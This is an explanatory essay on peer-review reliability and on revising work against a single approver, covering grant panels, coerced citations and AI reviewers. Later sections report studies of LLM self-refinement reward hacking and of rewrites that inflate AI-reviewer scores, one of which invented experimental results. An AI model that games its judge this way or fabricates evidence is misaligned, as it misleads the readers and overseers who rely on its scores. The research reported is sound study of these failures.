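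Nobody knows exactly why the two Australian panels agreed as much as they did. The 60 applications included many that neither panel wanted, so they may have varied widely in merit, which would make agreement easier. Early-career funding may also depend more on the applicant than on the project. Forscher and colleagues found that NIH reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other criterion, and suggest this may be because past grants and publications are easy to count. They add that such a shortcut can be reliable without being valid. If both panels counted publications, and publications are a poor guide to who will do good research, they agreed partly because they made the same error.

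### What discussion does to agreement

The Australian figures compare panels, but funders often treat agreement within a single panel as evidence too. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) show why that can mislead in *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They filmed four replica NIH panels, with 42 reviewers in total. The panels drew on the same 25 applications, though not every panel received all of them. On each panel, three reviewers scored each application alone, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half.

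The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| The same three, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made the members of each panel agree much more. Agreement between panels was lower after discussion, largely because of range restriction again. The top row includes all 25 applications, while the other rows include only those that a panel discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already −0.01 before discussion.

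Pier and colleagues also compared scores for the same 12 applications before and after discussion, each discussed by at least two panels. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. This is better evidence that panels moved apart, but it is still weak because the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These applications had also reached discussion because several panels had all scored them well beforehand, which kept the initial gap small. It is safer to conclude that discussion greatly increased agreement within panels without increasing it between them.

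In one example, two panels reviewed an application the researchers call Molloy, both starting from an average score of 3.0. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers announced final scores of 4, and the chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns for such a good score. One reviewer moved to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. The other panel's average stayed at 3.0. Anyone who saw only the first panel's three 5s might think the reviewers had reached them independently, when the chair's remark had prompted all three changes.

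Discussion turns differences between individual reviewers into differences between panels. A panel's shared opinion may contain real information, such as a fault that only one member had spotted, but it may also contain the preferences of whoever spoke most persuasively. Someone with only that panel's scores can't separate the two, because both raise agreement equally. Reviewers who have talked therefore don't count as independent, and a held-out rater should give a score before hearing the approver's opinion.

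The researchers counted 15 occasions on which one panel member challenged another's score. Panels with more such challenges also changed their scores more often, with a correlation of 0.98, but this is based on only eight data points. Pier and colleagues cite a larger comparison, in which two Finnish panels judged the same 65 applications and discussion likewise did not improve reliability. At NeurIPS, discussion also left the agreement between committees almost unchanged.

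Discussion may change fewer funding decisions than the changes in scores suggest. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

### Revising an application and submitting it again

In all the experiments so far, different people judged the same text. A resubmission also changes the text, usually in response to the first reviewers' comments. If it succeeds, the applicant may have improved the research plan, learned what the reviewers like, or had better luck.

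Luck alone can produce what looks like a large improvement. Suppose an application scores better than 75% of the others, but the funder pays for only the top 15%, so the applicant resubmits it unchanged to three new reviewers. According to Erosheva and colleagues, the average of three NIH reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.61. In a normal model with that reliability, the application should score slightly worse the second time, because a good score is partly good luck. It still has a 21% chance of being funded, compared with 15% for a typical application. Among the unchanged applications that succeed, the score improves by 0.8 standard deviations on average.

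A study that looks only at applications funded on resubmission would find a rise in scores even if no applicant had changed anything. Comparing all resubmissions, including those that failed again, avoids this bias. Unchanged near misses should score slightly lower on average the second time, so a rise across the whole group would show that the revisions had some effect. But it wouldn't show whether applicants had improved the work or accommodated the reviewers' wishes.

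A conversation in one of the filmed panels shows this problem. A reviewer had given an application called Foster a 4, and a colleague said that his description sounded more like a 5. Another panel member raised a serious weakness. The reviewer agreed, and added that he would improve his score to 2 if the applicants fixed that weakness in a resubmission. The colleague asked whether he was using the 4 to encourage them, and he said yes.

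A revision that met this reviewer's request would improve his score by two points. Other reviewers' scores would improve only if they had noticed the weakness and cared about it. The four panels disagreed considerably about the Foster application as a whole, giving it final scores from 29 to 45 on a scale where 10 is best and 90 is worst. If the weakness would have spoiled the research, fixing it is a real improvement, even if some reviewers had missed it. But if the request mainly reflected this reviewer's preference, most of the gain would disappear with new reviewers.

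New reviewers would also struggle to detect a modest improvement. If a revision improved an application by half a point, the reviewer in the earlier example would give the better version the better score only 57% of the time. These numbers may slightly understate a reviewer's accuracy when one person reads both versions, since a dislike of the topic would affect both scores and cancel out. But a reviewer who knows which version was revised may expect it to be better.

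Pier and colleagues nearly had the material for a direct test. They asked the applicants for both the rejected and funded versions of each revised application, but gave their panels only the rejected one. If other reviewers had scored the funded versions without seeing the original reviews, the difference in scores would have measured how much improvement held-out raters could see. With nine pairs of versions, twelve reviewers for each version, and the two-point errors of the earlier example, such a test could have detected an average improvement of one point, but could easily have missed an improvement of half a point.

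## Open peer review: articles revised until the reviewers approve

At most journals, an editor decides whether authors have revised an article enough. At F1000Research and three journals that use the same system (Wellcome Open Research, Gates Open Research and Open Research Europe), the reviewers decide. F1000Research's *For Reviewers* explains the steps. Staff check each submission for basic issues such as plagiarism and ethics, and the journal then publishes it online before peer review. Invited reviewers post signed reports, each with a verdict of Approved, Approved with Reservations or Not Approved. Once an article has two verdicts of Approved, or one of Approved and two of Approved with Reservations, PubMed and other research databases list it.

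Authors whose article does not pass can publish a new version, and the journal invites the original reviewers to judge it again. Every version and every report stays online. From the second version onwards, the authors therefore know their reviewers by name, and an article can pass without any held-out rater having seen it.

Signing their reviews may make reviewers kinder. Matsui, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of peer review on the contribution potential of scientific papers* that signed reviews were more positive in tone at PeerJ, a journal where reviewers can choose whether to give their names. Social pressure could explain the difference, or reviewers with good things to say may be more willing to sign.

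### Citing the reviewer's own work

A citation to the reviewer's own work is a good test of whether authors revise to suit one person, because it benefits that reviewer and hardly anyone else. Researchers' careers depend partly on how often others cite them, and some reviewers use their position to demand citations that the article doesn't need, a practice known as *coerced citation*. *Reviewer-coerced citation* (Wren, Valencia and Kelso, 2019) describes a reviewer whom the journal Bioinformatics banned for asking authors to add an average of 35 citations per review, about 90% of them to the reviewer's own papers.

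Barnett (2025), in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, looked for a link between citations and approval in 37,332 reviews from the four journals. The verdict was Approved in 54% of these reviews, Approved with Reservations in 38% and Not Approved in 8%. Barnett compared reviewers who judged the same version of the same article, so differences between articles couldn't affect the result. The table gives the estimated chance that a reviewer chose Approved.

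| | Version | Chance of approval if not | Chance of approval if so | Odds ratio (99.4% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article cited the reviewer | First | 51% | 46% | 0.84 (0.69–1.03) |
| The article cited the reviewer | Later | 48% | 60% | 1.61 (1.16–2.23) |
| The review cited the reviewer's own work | First | 51% | 37% | 0.57 (0.44–0.73) |
| The review cited the reviewer's own work | Later | 51% | 14% | 0.15 (0.08–0.30) |
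| The review cited other people's work | First | 53% | 37% | 0.53 (0.44–0.64) |
| The review cited other people's work | Later | 52% | 17% | 0.18 (0.10–0.30) |

The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of any other verdict. In later versions, the odds were 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 for reviewers whose work the article cited and 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92 for the others, a ratio of about 1.6. The interval for first versions includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference, so there is no clear sign that a citation helped at that stage.

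Suppose Smith and Jones both review the second version of an article that cites Jones but not Smith, and only Jones approves it. They have read the same text, so neither its quality nor an error they both make can explain the difference. Occasion noise could explain a single case, but not why the cited reviewer is repeatedly the one who approves. That must come from some difference between Jones and Smith. If it is the citation, the authors have won Jones's approval with a change that Smith, or any held-out rater, has no reason to reward.

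Jones might also be easier to please because authors tend to cite people who work on the same topic, and those people may like the topic more. But in that case cited reviewers should have been more favourable to first versions too, and if anything they were less so. The comparison is imperfect because an article that two reviewers approve at once needs no second version, so the later versions come from a more disputed set of articles.

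Barnett also examined 441 reviews by reviewers who weren't cited in the first version and had brought up their own work in their first report. These reviewers approved the second version 92% of the time when it cited them, compared with 76% when it didn't (odds ratio 3.5, 95% interval 2.0 to 6.1). Barnett concludes that some reviewers treat peer review as a transaction.

If the citation caused the whole gap, then 16 of every 92 approvals given to authors who complied, or about one in six, depended on it. But few reviews involve such a request. Even if all 441 reviewers had received their citation, a gap of 16 points would mean only about 70 extra approvals out of 8,995 reviews of second versions. Citations to the reviewer therefore have little influence on approval overall. They are also easier to count than other things a reviewer may want in the article, such as a favourite theory or statistical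 method, because no database records whether the authors supplied those.

### Other explanations for the link

Some requests for citations are legitimate, since a reviewer is often an expert on the work that the authors have overlooked. In the table, reviewers who brought up other people's work withheld approval about as often as those who brought up their own, so pointing out missing literature goes with having reservations, regardless of whose work it is. Barnett read a random sample of 20 reviews that cited the reviewer's own work. Some gave a specific reason for the citation, while others only vaguely suggested that the authors might consider the work.

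Reviewers who cited other people's work were also more likely to choose Not Approved, while those who cited their own were not. Barnett suggests that reviewers who want a citation may prefer to give the authors a chance to add it. The effect of a citation in later versions also appears only when Approved is compared with the two lower verdicts. When Barnett counted Approved with Reservations as favourable, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, with an interval from 0.59 to 2.13.

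A reviewer of Barnett's article for the journal eLife pointed out that authors who ignore a request for citations may ignore other suggestions as well. The missing citation would then be a sign of a poor revision, and the reviewer could be right to withhold approval. Barnett replied that this probably happens but doesn't distort the result, because stubborn authors receive as many requests for citations as compliant ones do. That reply works for the comparison between reviewers who asked for citations and reviewers who didn't, but not for the analysis of the 441 reviews, which compares authors who complied with authors who refused. Authors who are generally more willing to comply would be more likely both to add the citation and to get the reviewer's approval.

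Barnett also did not match these 441 reviews by article, and the analysis was not part of the original plan. The matched comparison of later versions is more reliable because both reviewers judged the same revision. The authors may still have answered one reviewer's criticisms more fully than the other's.

Authors seem more likely to add a requested citation when it benefits the reviewer. Peebles, Scandlyn and Hesp (2020), in *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review*, read 932 signed reports on 373 articles in BMC Medicine. Authors added 65% of the requested citations to the reviewer's own work, but only 52% of the other requested citations. In the 35 articles where reviewers had requested only citations to their own work, the authors always added at least one. Reviewers may know their own papers well enough to suggest them only where they fit,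 but the authors may also have wanted to please someone whose name they knew. The journal had accepted all of these articles, so authors in general may comply less often.

First-round reviews at conferences avoid the problem of compliance, because the authors haven't revised anything yet. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) analysed such reviews from a machine learning conference and a conference on economics and computation. After controlling for paper quality and reviewer expertise, they found that citing a reviewer raised that reviewer's score by about 0.23 on a five-point scale at the economics conference, and by up to 0.42 on a six-point scale at the machine learning conference. A full point from one reviewer moved a submission up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 of a point would move it by only 2% or 3%.

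These results suggest that reviewers can favour papers that cite them even when no bargaining takes place. Barnett saw no such preference in first versions. The difference may arise because F1000Research reviewers judge only whether the work is valid, which leaves less room for preference than rating conference papers that compete for limited places, but this is a guess.

Barnett proposes a change for important or controversial articles that would measure the effect more directly. Reviewers would first judge a version with the references hidden, then see the references and say whether they wanted to change their verdict. F1000, the journals' publisher, has instead started to check reviews that contain three or more citations to the reviewer's own articles. This check will probably miss most requests. At BMC Medicine, reviewers who asked for citations to themselves typically asked for one,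 and in Barnett's data whether a reviewer was cited at all predicted approval better than the number of citations did. Making reviews public is also unlikely to deter these requests much, since the reviews in a random sample of 200 averaged only 1.2 views each per year.

### Do the revisions improve articles?

Reviewers usually think better of a paper after its authors have responded. Among papers that the machine learning conference ICLR accepted in 2023, Arbuzov and colleagues counted about seventy ratings that rose for every one that fell. But the higher ratings helped those papers get accepted. The scores also can't show how often the authors had improved the paper and how often the reviewer had corrected a mistaken first opinion. Someone outside the review would have to compare the versions to find out.

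In *Readers evaluation of effect of peer-review and editing on quality of articles* (Pierie, 1996), 100 readers, from medical students to specialists, compared the submitted, accepted and published versions of 50 articles from the Dutch Journal of Medicine, all typed to look identical. They saw significant improvement after peer review on 14 of 23 questions, including overall quality, and further improvement after editing on 11 of 16. These readers were fully held-out raters, but 72% of them correctly identified which version was which despite the identical typing. The analysis also reduced their answers to whether a version was better, so we learn little about how much better it was.

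Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues' (2007) *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomized trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, in which two evaluators scored 115 papers before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180. Papers that went to the usual two clinical reviewers gained 4.5 points. The submitted papers had a standard deviation of 19, so the gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The evaluators knew which version was revised, which may have led them to score it more generously.

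The 2007 trial gives stronger evidence about adding a third reviewer. A randomly chosen half of the papers also went to a statistician, and these papers gained 5.5 points more than the rest (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7). The evaluators' knowing which version came last can't explain this difference, because authors in both groups had revised their papers and the evaluators didn't know which ones a statistician had reviewed. They guessed correctly 61% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The largest gains were in statistical methods, clear reporting and study design, so the authors had fixed things that someone other than the reviewer could recognise. But Cobo, one of the two evaluators, is also a statistician and may value the same things as the statistical reviewers.

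A later trial, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues' (2011) *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, used separate people to score the papers. Cobo wrote an extra review of every paper, asking for details that medical articles should report under published guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned 51 of the 92 papers to have this review sent to their authors. Three junior statisticians then judged the results without knowing which papers these were. Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers assigned to the extra review and 20% of the others. The average gain was 0.25 points larger with the extra review on a five-point scale, though the interval, −0.05 to 0.54, just includes zero. With ordinary review alone, papers gained 0.27 points, again about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most items on the statisticians' detailed scoring form matched the guidelines Cobo had used,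 so authors who received the extra review learned some of what the judges would look for.

In both trials, the papers that editors accepted were better at submission than those they rejected. In the 2007 trial, the rejected papers started 15 points lower, over three times the gain from ordinary review. In the 2011 trial, the gap was about half a standard deviation, nearly twice the gain from ordinary review. At this journal, acceptance was therefore a better indicator of how good a paper had been at submission than of how much revision had improved it.

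Comparisons across many journals also find modest gains. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, compared 56 preprints (manuscripts posted online before journal review) with their published versions. Three evaluators checked whether each version reported items such as the source of the animals or the statistical test. The share of items reported rose from 67.6% to 72.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 7.0). The gain was 3.3 points without conflict-of-interest statements, which journals typically require from everyone. In 27% of the pairs, the published version reported less than the preprint. The evaluators could usually tell which version a journal had published, which could have biased them, but checking whether an article names its statistical test is less subjective than rating its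 overall quality.

More prominent journals may change articles more. HealthDay (2025) reports on a study that compared 496 clinical trial abstracts submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine with the versions eventually published, there or elsewhere. Of the abstracts published in five leading general medical journals, 72% had improved in at least one respect, compared with 48% of those in other journals. The conclusion changed more often than any other part.

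Most of this evidence concerns how well authors report their research, and a clearly reported study can still be wrong. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) measures impact by citations instead. In its sample of 8,000 Nature Communications papers, those that received more demanding reviews were later cited more, but reviewers may ask more of ambitious papers, which would attract citations anyway.

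Authors are also less willing to make changes that take a lot of work. *ARIES* (2023) classified 182 reviewer comments by what they asked for and whether the authors acted on them. Authors were most likely to comply when asked to define a term or discuss related work, although few comments asked for either. They were least likely to comply when asked to compare their method with another, add a component to it or try it on more data, which are the changes that could have shown whether the method worked.

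## Essays and research papers revised against an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can return comments on a draft within minutes, so an author can go through more rounds of revision in a day than most journals would allow in a year. If the author is also a language model, revision can continue until the reviewer accepts a draft, without any person reading the drafts.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on such a loop, using 23 college application essays by real applicants. One copy of a language model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggesting improvements. A second copy of the same model then rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. Pan and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, both of which newer models have long since surpassed.

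They also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds as held-out raters. Three of them scored each version under the same rubric. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so none could favour a version for being the later one.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and levelled off well above the human scores, which had fallen by the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the human scores, like the judge's, rose steadily. On the other parts, such as depth and style, the human scores did not rise further after the first rewrite, and sometimes fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose in the later ones and the gap was smaller than with GPT-3.5.

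In one GPT-3.5 example, a student describes learning to lead a school speaking team. After the first rewrite, the judge raised the mark for detail from 5 to 8, although the new version added hardly any detail. The second rewrite changed a few more words and added two sentences spelling out the lesson, and the judge raised the mark for depth from 7 to 9. In the third round, the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge cut the mark for detail from 9 to 7. Occasion noise alone could therefore change a mark by as much as some of the rewrites had.

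### A judge that can see the earlier drafts

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each version without access to the earlier drafts or its own earlier comments. These scores stayed close to the human ones.

If the rewrites had appealed only to GPT-3.5's stable preferences, they would also have raised its scores on a fresh reading. Most of the inflation must therefore have come from the conversation, which included the judge's earlier feedback and the author's responses to it. A teacher who has guided a student through five drafts may be too generous for the same reason.

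Pan and colleagues instead attribute the gap between judge and people to the author and the judge being the same model. Both would misread the rubric in the same ways, so the drafts would drift towards text that both overrated. The control doesn't fit this well, since the model didn't overrate the essay when it read it alone. But seeing earlier drafts can't be the whole explanation either. The gap was clear when both copies saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was no longer statistically significant when one copy saw more than the other. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, the researchers could easily have missed a real gap.

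Anyone who revises a draft against an AI reviewer can submit the final version to the same model in a new session before trusting its score. This removes the effect of the earlier conversation, but the new score still reflects the model's preferences and errors.

### Papers revised with new experiments

Later systems often build this precaution in. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave their AI reviewer one version of a paper at a time, with no memory of earlier versions or scores. Their system is the best case for thinking that revising against one AI reviewer improves the work, because between rounds the AI author could change the paper's code, run new experiments and add comparisons with other methods, as well as edit the text.

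Vats and colleagues started with 30 papers submitted to ICLR, of which the conference had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted five. The AI author revised each paper once using the conference's written reviews, then four more times using the AI reviewer's comments. The process took about nine hours and $65 per paper. Vats and colleagues also scored every version with Stanford Reviewer, an AI reviewer built elsewhere, and never showed those scores to the AI author.

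The system's own reviewer gave the original papers an average of 5.37 out of 10 and the best revision of each paper 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, the held-out rater, rose by 0.65 points, from 5.50 to 6.15. The raw transfer ratio is 0.65 ÷ 1.16 = 0.56. Vats and colleagues conclude that the revisions reflect "genuine gains in paper quality".

However, they picked the best revision of each paper after seeing the scores. They list every round's score for ten randomly chosen papers, so readers can see how much the picking contributed.

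| Version | Average score from the system's own reviewer |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| First revision | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 5.1 |
| Third revision | 5.8 |
| Fourth revision | 5.7 |
| Fifth revision | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

An author who kept the last version would have gained 0.5 points on average, while one who kept the best-scoring version would have gained 1.3. Scores for a single paper varied a good deal. One paper started at 5 and then received 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. Across the ten papers, the scores of a paper's five revisions had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If all of that variation were luck, picking the highest of five scores would add about 1.25 points on average, more than the entire 1.16-point gain Vats and colleagues report. Some of the variation must reflect real differences between revisions, so luck adds less than 1.25 points, but we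 still can't treat the reported gain as a measure of improvement.

This doesn't necessarily count against the held-out result. If Stanford Reviewer's 6.15 is the average for the versions that the system's own reviewer scored highest, luck in the own reviewer's scores inflates only the 1.16 gain, and more of the lasting improvement transferred than the ratio of 0.56 suggests. If the 6.15 is instead the average for the versions that Stanford Reviewer itself scored highest, luck inflates both gains. The paper's description allows either reading. The averages for each round are better evidence because they involve no selection, and Stanford Reviewer's also rose in later rounds.

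The two reviewers also use different scales. The system's own reviewer gives whole numbers, while Stanford Reviewer gives decimals, though it gave six of the ten original papers exactly 5.2. The standard deviation of the original scores was about 0.95 for the system's own reviewer and 0.62 for Stanford Reviewer. Dividing each gain by its reviewer's standard deviation raises the transfer ratio from 0.56 to about 0.86. Ten papers are too few to settle the ratio, but the raw figure clearly shouldn't be taken literally.

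A more serious doubt is that both reviewers are language models and may share preferences that people don't have. Vats and colleagues report that, across 650 papers, their reviewer's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.57 and Stanford Reviewer's at 0.51. But those papers were by different people, and they differ from each other much more than drafts of one paper do. Vats and colleagues report no human scores for the revised papers.

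In a control condition, the AI author never saw the reviewer's comments and received the same general instruction in every round to criticise its own work. Its scores rose considerably less, and Vats and colleagues infer that the reviewer's feedback produced most of the improvement. That may be right, but Stanford Reviewer didn't score the control papers, so part of the difference could come from the first reviewer's preferences, which only the guided author could learn.

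### What the new experiments could fix

Some of the added research is convincing in itself. One paper described an attack that plants a hidden flaw in an image model, so that the model produces ruined images whenever a certain patch appears in the input. The original paper measured the damage by the total loss of image quality. The revision noted that the patch covers a tenth of the input, which harms the output even if nobody has tampered with the model, and split the 76.4% loss into 30.4 points from the patch covering the input and 46.0 points from the attack.

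That is a real correction, and anyone with the code can repeat the measurement. The same revision reported perfect detection of the attack after testing on only 15 images, which the AI reviewer criticised.

Across the 30 papers, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or thin evidence, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, such as a lack of novelty. Part of this difference comes from the rules, which required the AI author to keep the paper's central contribution and to leave unresolved any complaint it could meet only by replacing that contribution.

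Most of the remaining complaints about novelty seem fair. Vats and colleagues examined the 14 that cited earlier work and found that every cited paper existed and was relevant. In two cases, though, the earlier work was a previous version of the paper under review, so no revision could have resolved the complaint.

*HLER* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 12 economics papers that an AI system wrote and then revised against its own reviewer. The average overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3. Clarity gained 2.1 points and the credibility of the causal argument gained 1.4, but novelty gained only 0.3. For ten of the 12 papers, the reviewer had first asked for more checks on whether the results held under different assumptions.

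These are the approver's own scores, but the small change in novelty is mildly reassuring. If a reviewer has simply become more generous, all the marks should rise, including those for things the author hasn't changed. That happened with the essay about the speaking team, whose originality mark rose from 6 to 8 although the story stayed the same.

### Papers that nobody edited

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested whether changes in wording alone can alter a paper's review score, using 984 papers submitted to conferences on language processing. A language model reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. In the main condition, it could make only superficial changes, such as clarifying sentences or rearranging passages. The overall score rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%.

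Hatzel and colleagues also had the model score the original papers again without any edits.

| What happened to the paper | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Similar edits, under looser instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edits, even invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

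Scores rose for 27% of the papers when nobody had changed a word (first row) and for 36% after superficial edits. The edits added only nine percentage points to the share that rose and took six from the share that fell, and the average score increased by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A higher score from an AI reviewer is only about 1.3 times as likely after cosmetic edits as after none (36 ÷ 27), so an author's report of one is weak evidence that the edits helped.

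The figures compare the first score with the last, so an author who stops revising as soon as the score rises would see more rises in every row, including the first.

Rejected papers benefited more from superficial edits, with 42% going up and 19% going down, compared with 26% and 29% when nobody edited them. Allowing the model to invent evidence helped surprisingly little. The model mostly added material about methods, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training kept it from fabricating evidence outright or that the additions contradicted the rest of the paper. The same model edited and reviewed the papers throughout, and no person or other model judged the edited versions, so the experiment measures the approver's gain but not the transfer ratio.

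### Rewriting without new research

Averages over randomly chosen papers are less vulnerable to this kind of luck, because scores that are too high by chance roughly cancel out those that are too low. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports such an average for 60 ICLR papers. A language model read an AI review of each paper and rewrote the paper once, without running any experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the score rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

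The reviewing models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all raised scores more often than they lowered them, which suggests that the gains weren't specific to one model. OpenAI's models tended to raise their scores more, perhaps because the rewriting models were also OpenAI's. The rewriting model worked from an AI review that included a score, so we can't simply treat these reviewers as held-out raters.

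Baumann and colleagues call the practice *paper laundering* and regard the gain in scores as manipulation. The rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust". The researchers also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite added an experiment that nobody had run, with invented accuracy figures, and another added a theorem without a proof.

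Invented results are a different problem from flattering prose. A human reader who trusts the figures would also think better of the paper, so a held-out rater might confirm the gain. Someone would have to run the experiment to expose the error.

Such additions may partly explain why Baumann and colleagues found a clearer effect than Hatzel and colleagues, who point out that the earlier study's instructions could encourage changes of substance. When Hatzel and colleagues used similar instructions without those parts, the scores barely moved. But they also used a smaller editing model, and the choice of model affects the scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewrites by Opus 4.8 raised scores by 0.29 points on average across several AI reviewers, while rewrites by GPT-5.5 raised them by only 0.02. Most of the change came within two rounds.

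The same study suggests that papers rewritten because of a bad score will tend to score higher even if they are no better. Papers that an AI reviewer had first scored from 1 to 3 gained 1.42 points after the rewrite, while those it had scored from 8 to 10 lost 0.88. When the researchers grouped the papers by human ratings instead, the effect of rewriting was about the same at every level of quality. The large gains for low scorers are therefore probably due in part to *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise on a second reading. The limits of the scale also contribute, because a paper scored near the bottom has little room to fall.

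Better wording still has some value, and Baumann and colleagues accept that a model can make a paper more readable. They object that it does so without adding any science. Nobody scored the two versions blind by a human reviewer's standards, so their data don't measure how much readers benefit.

*APRES* describes a system that rewrites a paper to score higher on an AI reviewer's criteria, which the researchers selected because scores on them predicted later citations. The researchers instructed it not to change the experimental results. Human experts preferred the revised paper to the original 79% of the time, so people could also see at least some of what the AI reviewer rewarded. But these preferences don't measure how much better the revised version was, and the research itself was the same in both.

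### A preference that revision did not shift

An AI reviewer may also give low scores to a certain kind of paper, and no amount of rewording will then raise them much. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which AI reviewers judged 100 human-written ICLR papers alongside papers written by an AI system. Papers with an average score below 6 went back for revision, for up to six rounds of review in total. A language model revised the text in response to the reviews but ran no new experiments.

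For the human-written papers, the first revision raised the average score by about 0.3 points with each of three reviewing models. Since only low-scoring papers went back for revision, some of this gain is probably regression to the mean. Li and colleagues did not report how the reviewers would have scored the unrevised papers a second time.

Most of the human-written papers still at the bottom after six rounds were about the limitations or risks of AI models. They included studies of unfairness, why models fail, and ways to get around their safeguards.

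| Version | Score from GPT-5.5 | Score from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Score from Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.60 | 5.70 |
| First revision | 4.85 | 5.80 | 5.70 |
| Second revision | 4.75 | 5.70 | 5.80 |
| Third revision | 4.85 | 5.40 | 6.05 |
| Fourth revision | 4.80 | 5.60 | 6.10 |
| Fifth revision | 4.75 | 5.15 | 5.75 |

The flat scores alone don't prove bias, because Li and colleagues found this group by looking at papers whose scores had stayed low. A better test paired each paper on limitations with one that proposed a new method and that human reviewers had given the same score. The AI reviewers scored the papers on limitations 0.48, 0.31 and 0.48 points lower. Human reviewers at ICLR had given the persistently low-scoring papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and the conference had accepted several of them.

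A human committee would see this preference as a taste of the AI reviewers, but the three models share the error, so a second AI reviewer would probably repeat it. Agreement between Stanford Reviewer and the reviewer in Vats and colleagues' system is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a human reviewer's agreement would be.

In the simulation, all three models also scored the AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human-written ones on the same topics, although the AI author had predicted its experimental results without running the experiments. Li and colleagues showed 15 pairs to people with graduate training in computer science, who chose the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI reviewers, because the researchers had picked the pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI-written paper, and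 some of those gaps would have shrunk with any new judge.

Polishing had a similar effect. When a language model rewrote 40% of the text in each human-written paper while keeping the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

### New work or new wording

Li and colleagues also checked what the revisions had fixed. They took 22 pairs of original and revised papers and used a language model to find complaints that the AI reviewers had made only about the original. Two people then looked for the corresponding changes in the text. They set aside 56 complaints that rewriting couldn't have met, such as requests for new comparisons. Of the other 174, the revisions had addressed 81, or 47%.

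Li and colleagues see this as consistent with the higher scores. But it also means that 93 complaints disappeared even though the author could have fixed them in the text but hadn't. Including the 56 that needed new work, 149 of the 230 missing complaints, or 65%, disappeared without a repair. The reviewers probably just raised different points the second time. A reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts avoids the inflation seen in the essay experiment, but it may also fail to repeat a valid objection. If Vats and colleagues counted a weakness as resolved whenever it no longer appeared in a review, their figure of 128 out of 150 is probably too high.

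These cases differ most in whether the author did new work between rounds. A new experiment can change what we know about the method, but explaining why a comparison is missing doesn't provide the comparison. Rewording can make a paper easier to understand, which the experts in *APRES* seem to have valued, but it can't make a weak result stronger. Beyond a certain point, it may improve only the judge's rating, as happened with GPT-3.5.

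The approver's score hardly distinguishes research and revision from rewriting alone. In Vats and colleagues' ten listed papers, nine hours of research and revision raised the average score by 0.5 points from the original to the last version. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, a single rewrite without any research raised the average score by 0.45 points. The papers and reviewers differed, so we can't conclude that the two methods were equally effective, but a reader who saw only a gain of half a point couldn't tell which had been used.

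The human evidence also doesn't settle the question. People compared the reworded papers in *APRES*, but there are no human scores for the papers that Vats and colleagues' system revised with new experiments, where a large improvement is more plausible. Human reviewers could score the original and last revision of each of those 30 papers without knowing which was which. Someone would also need to rerun the added experiments, since a reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell a real result from an invented one.

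## Language models optimized against a single reward model

Training a language model on ratings takes far more judgements than people can give, so developers score outputs with a reward model fitted to a limited number of human choices. The reward model is then the approver, and its scores reflect the quality that the human raters recognised, the errors those raters shared, and its own mistakes.

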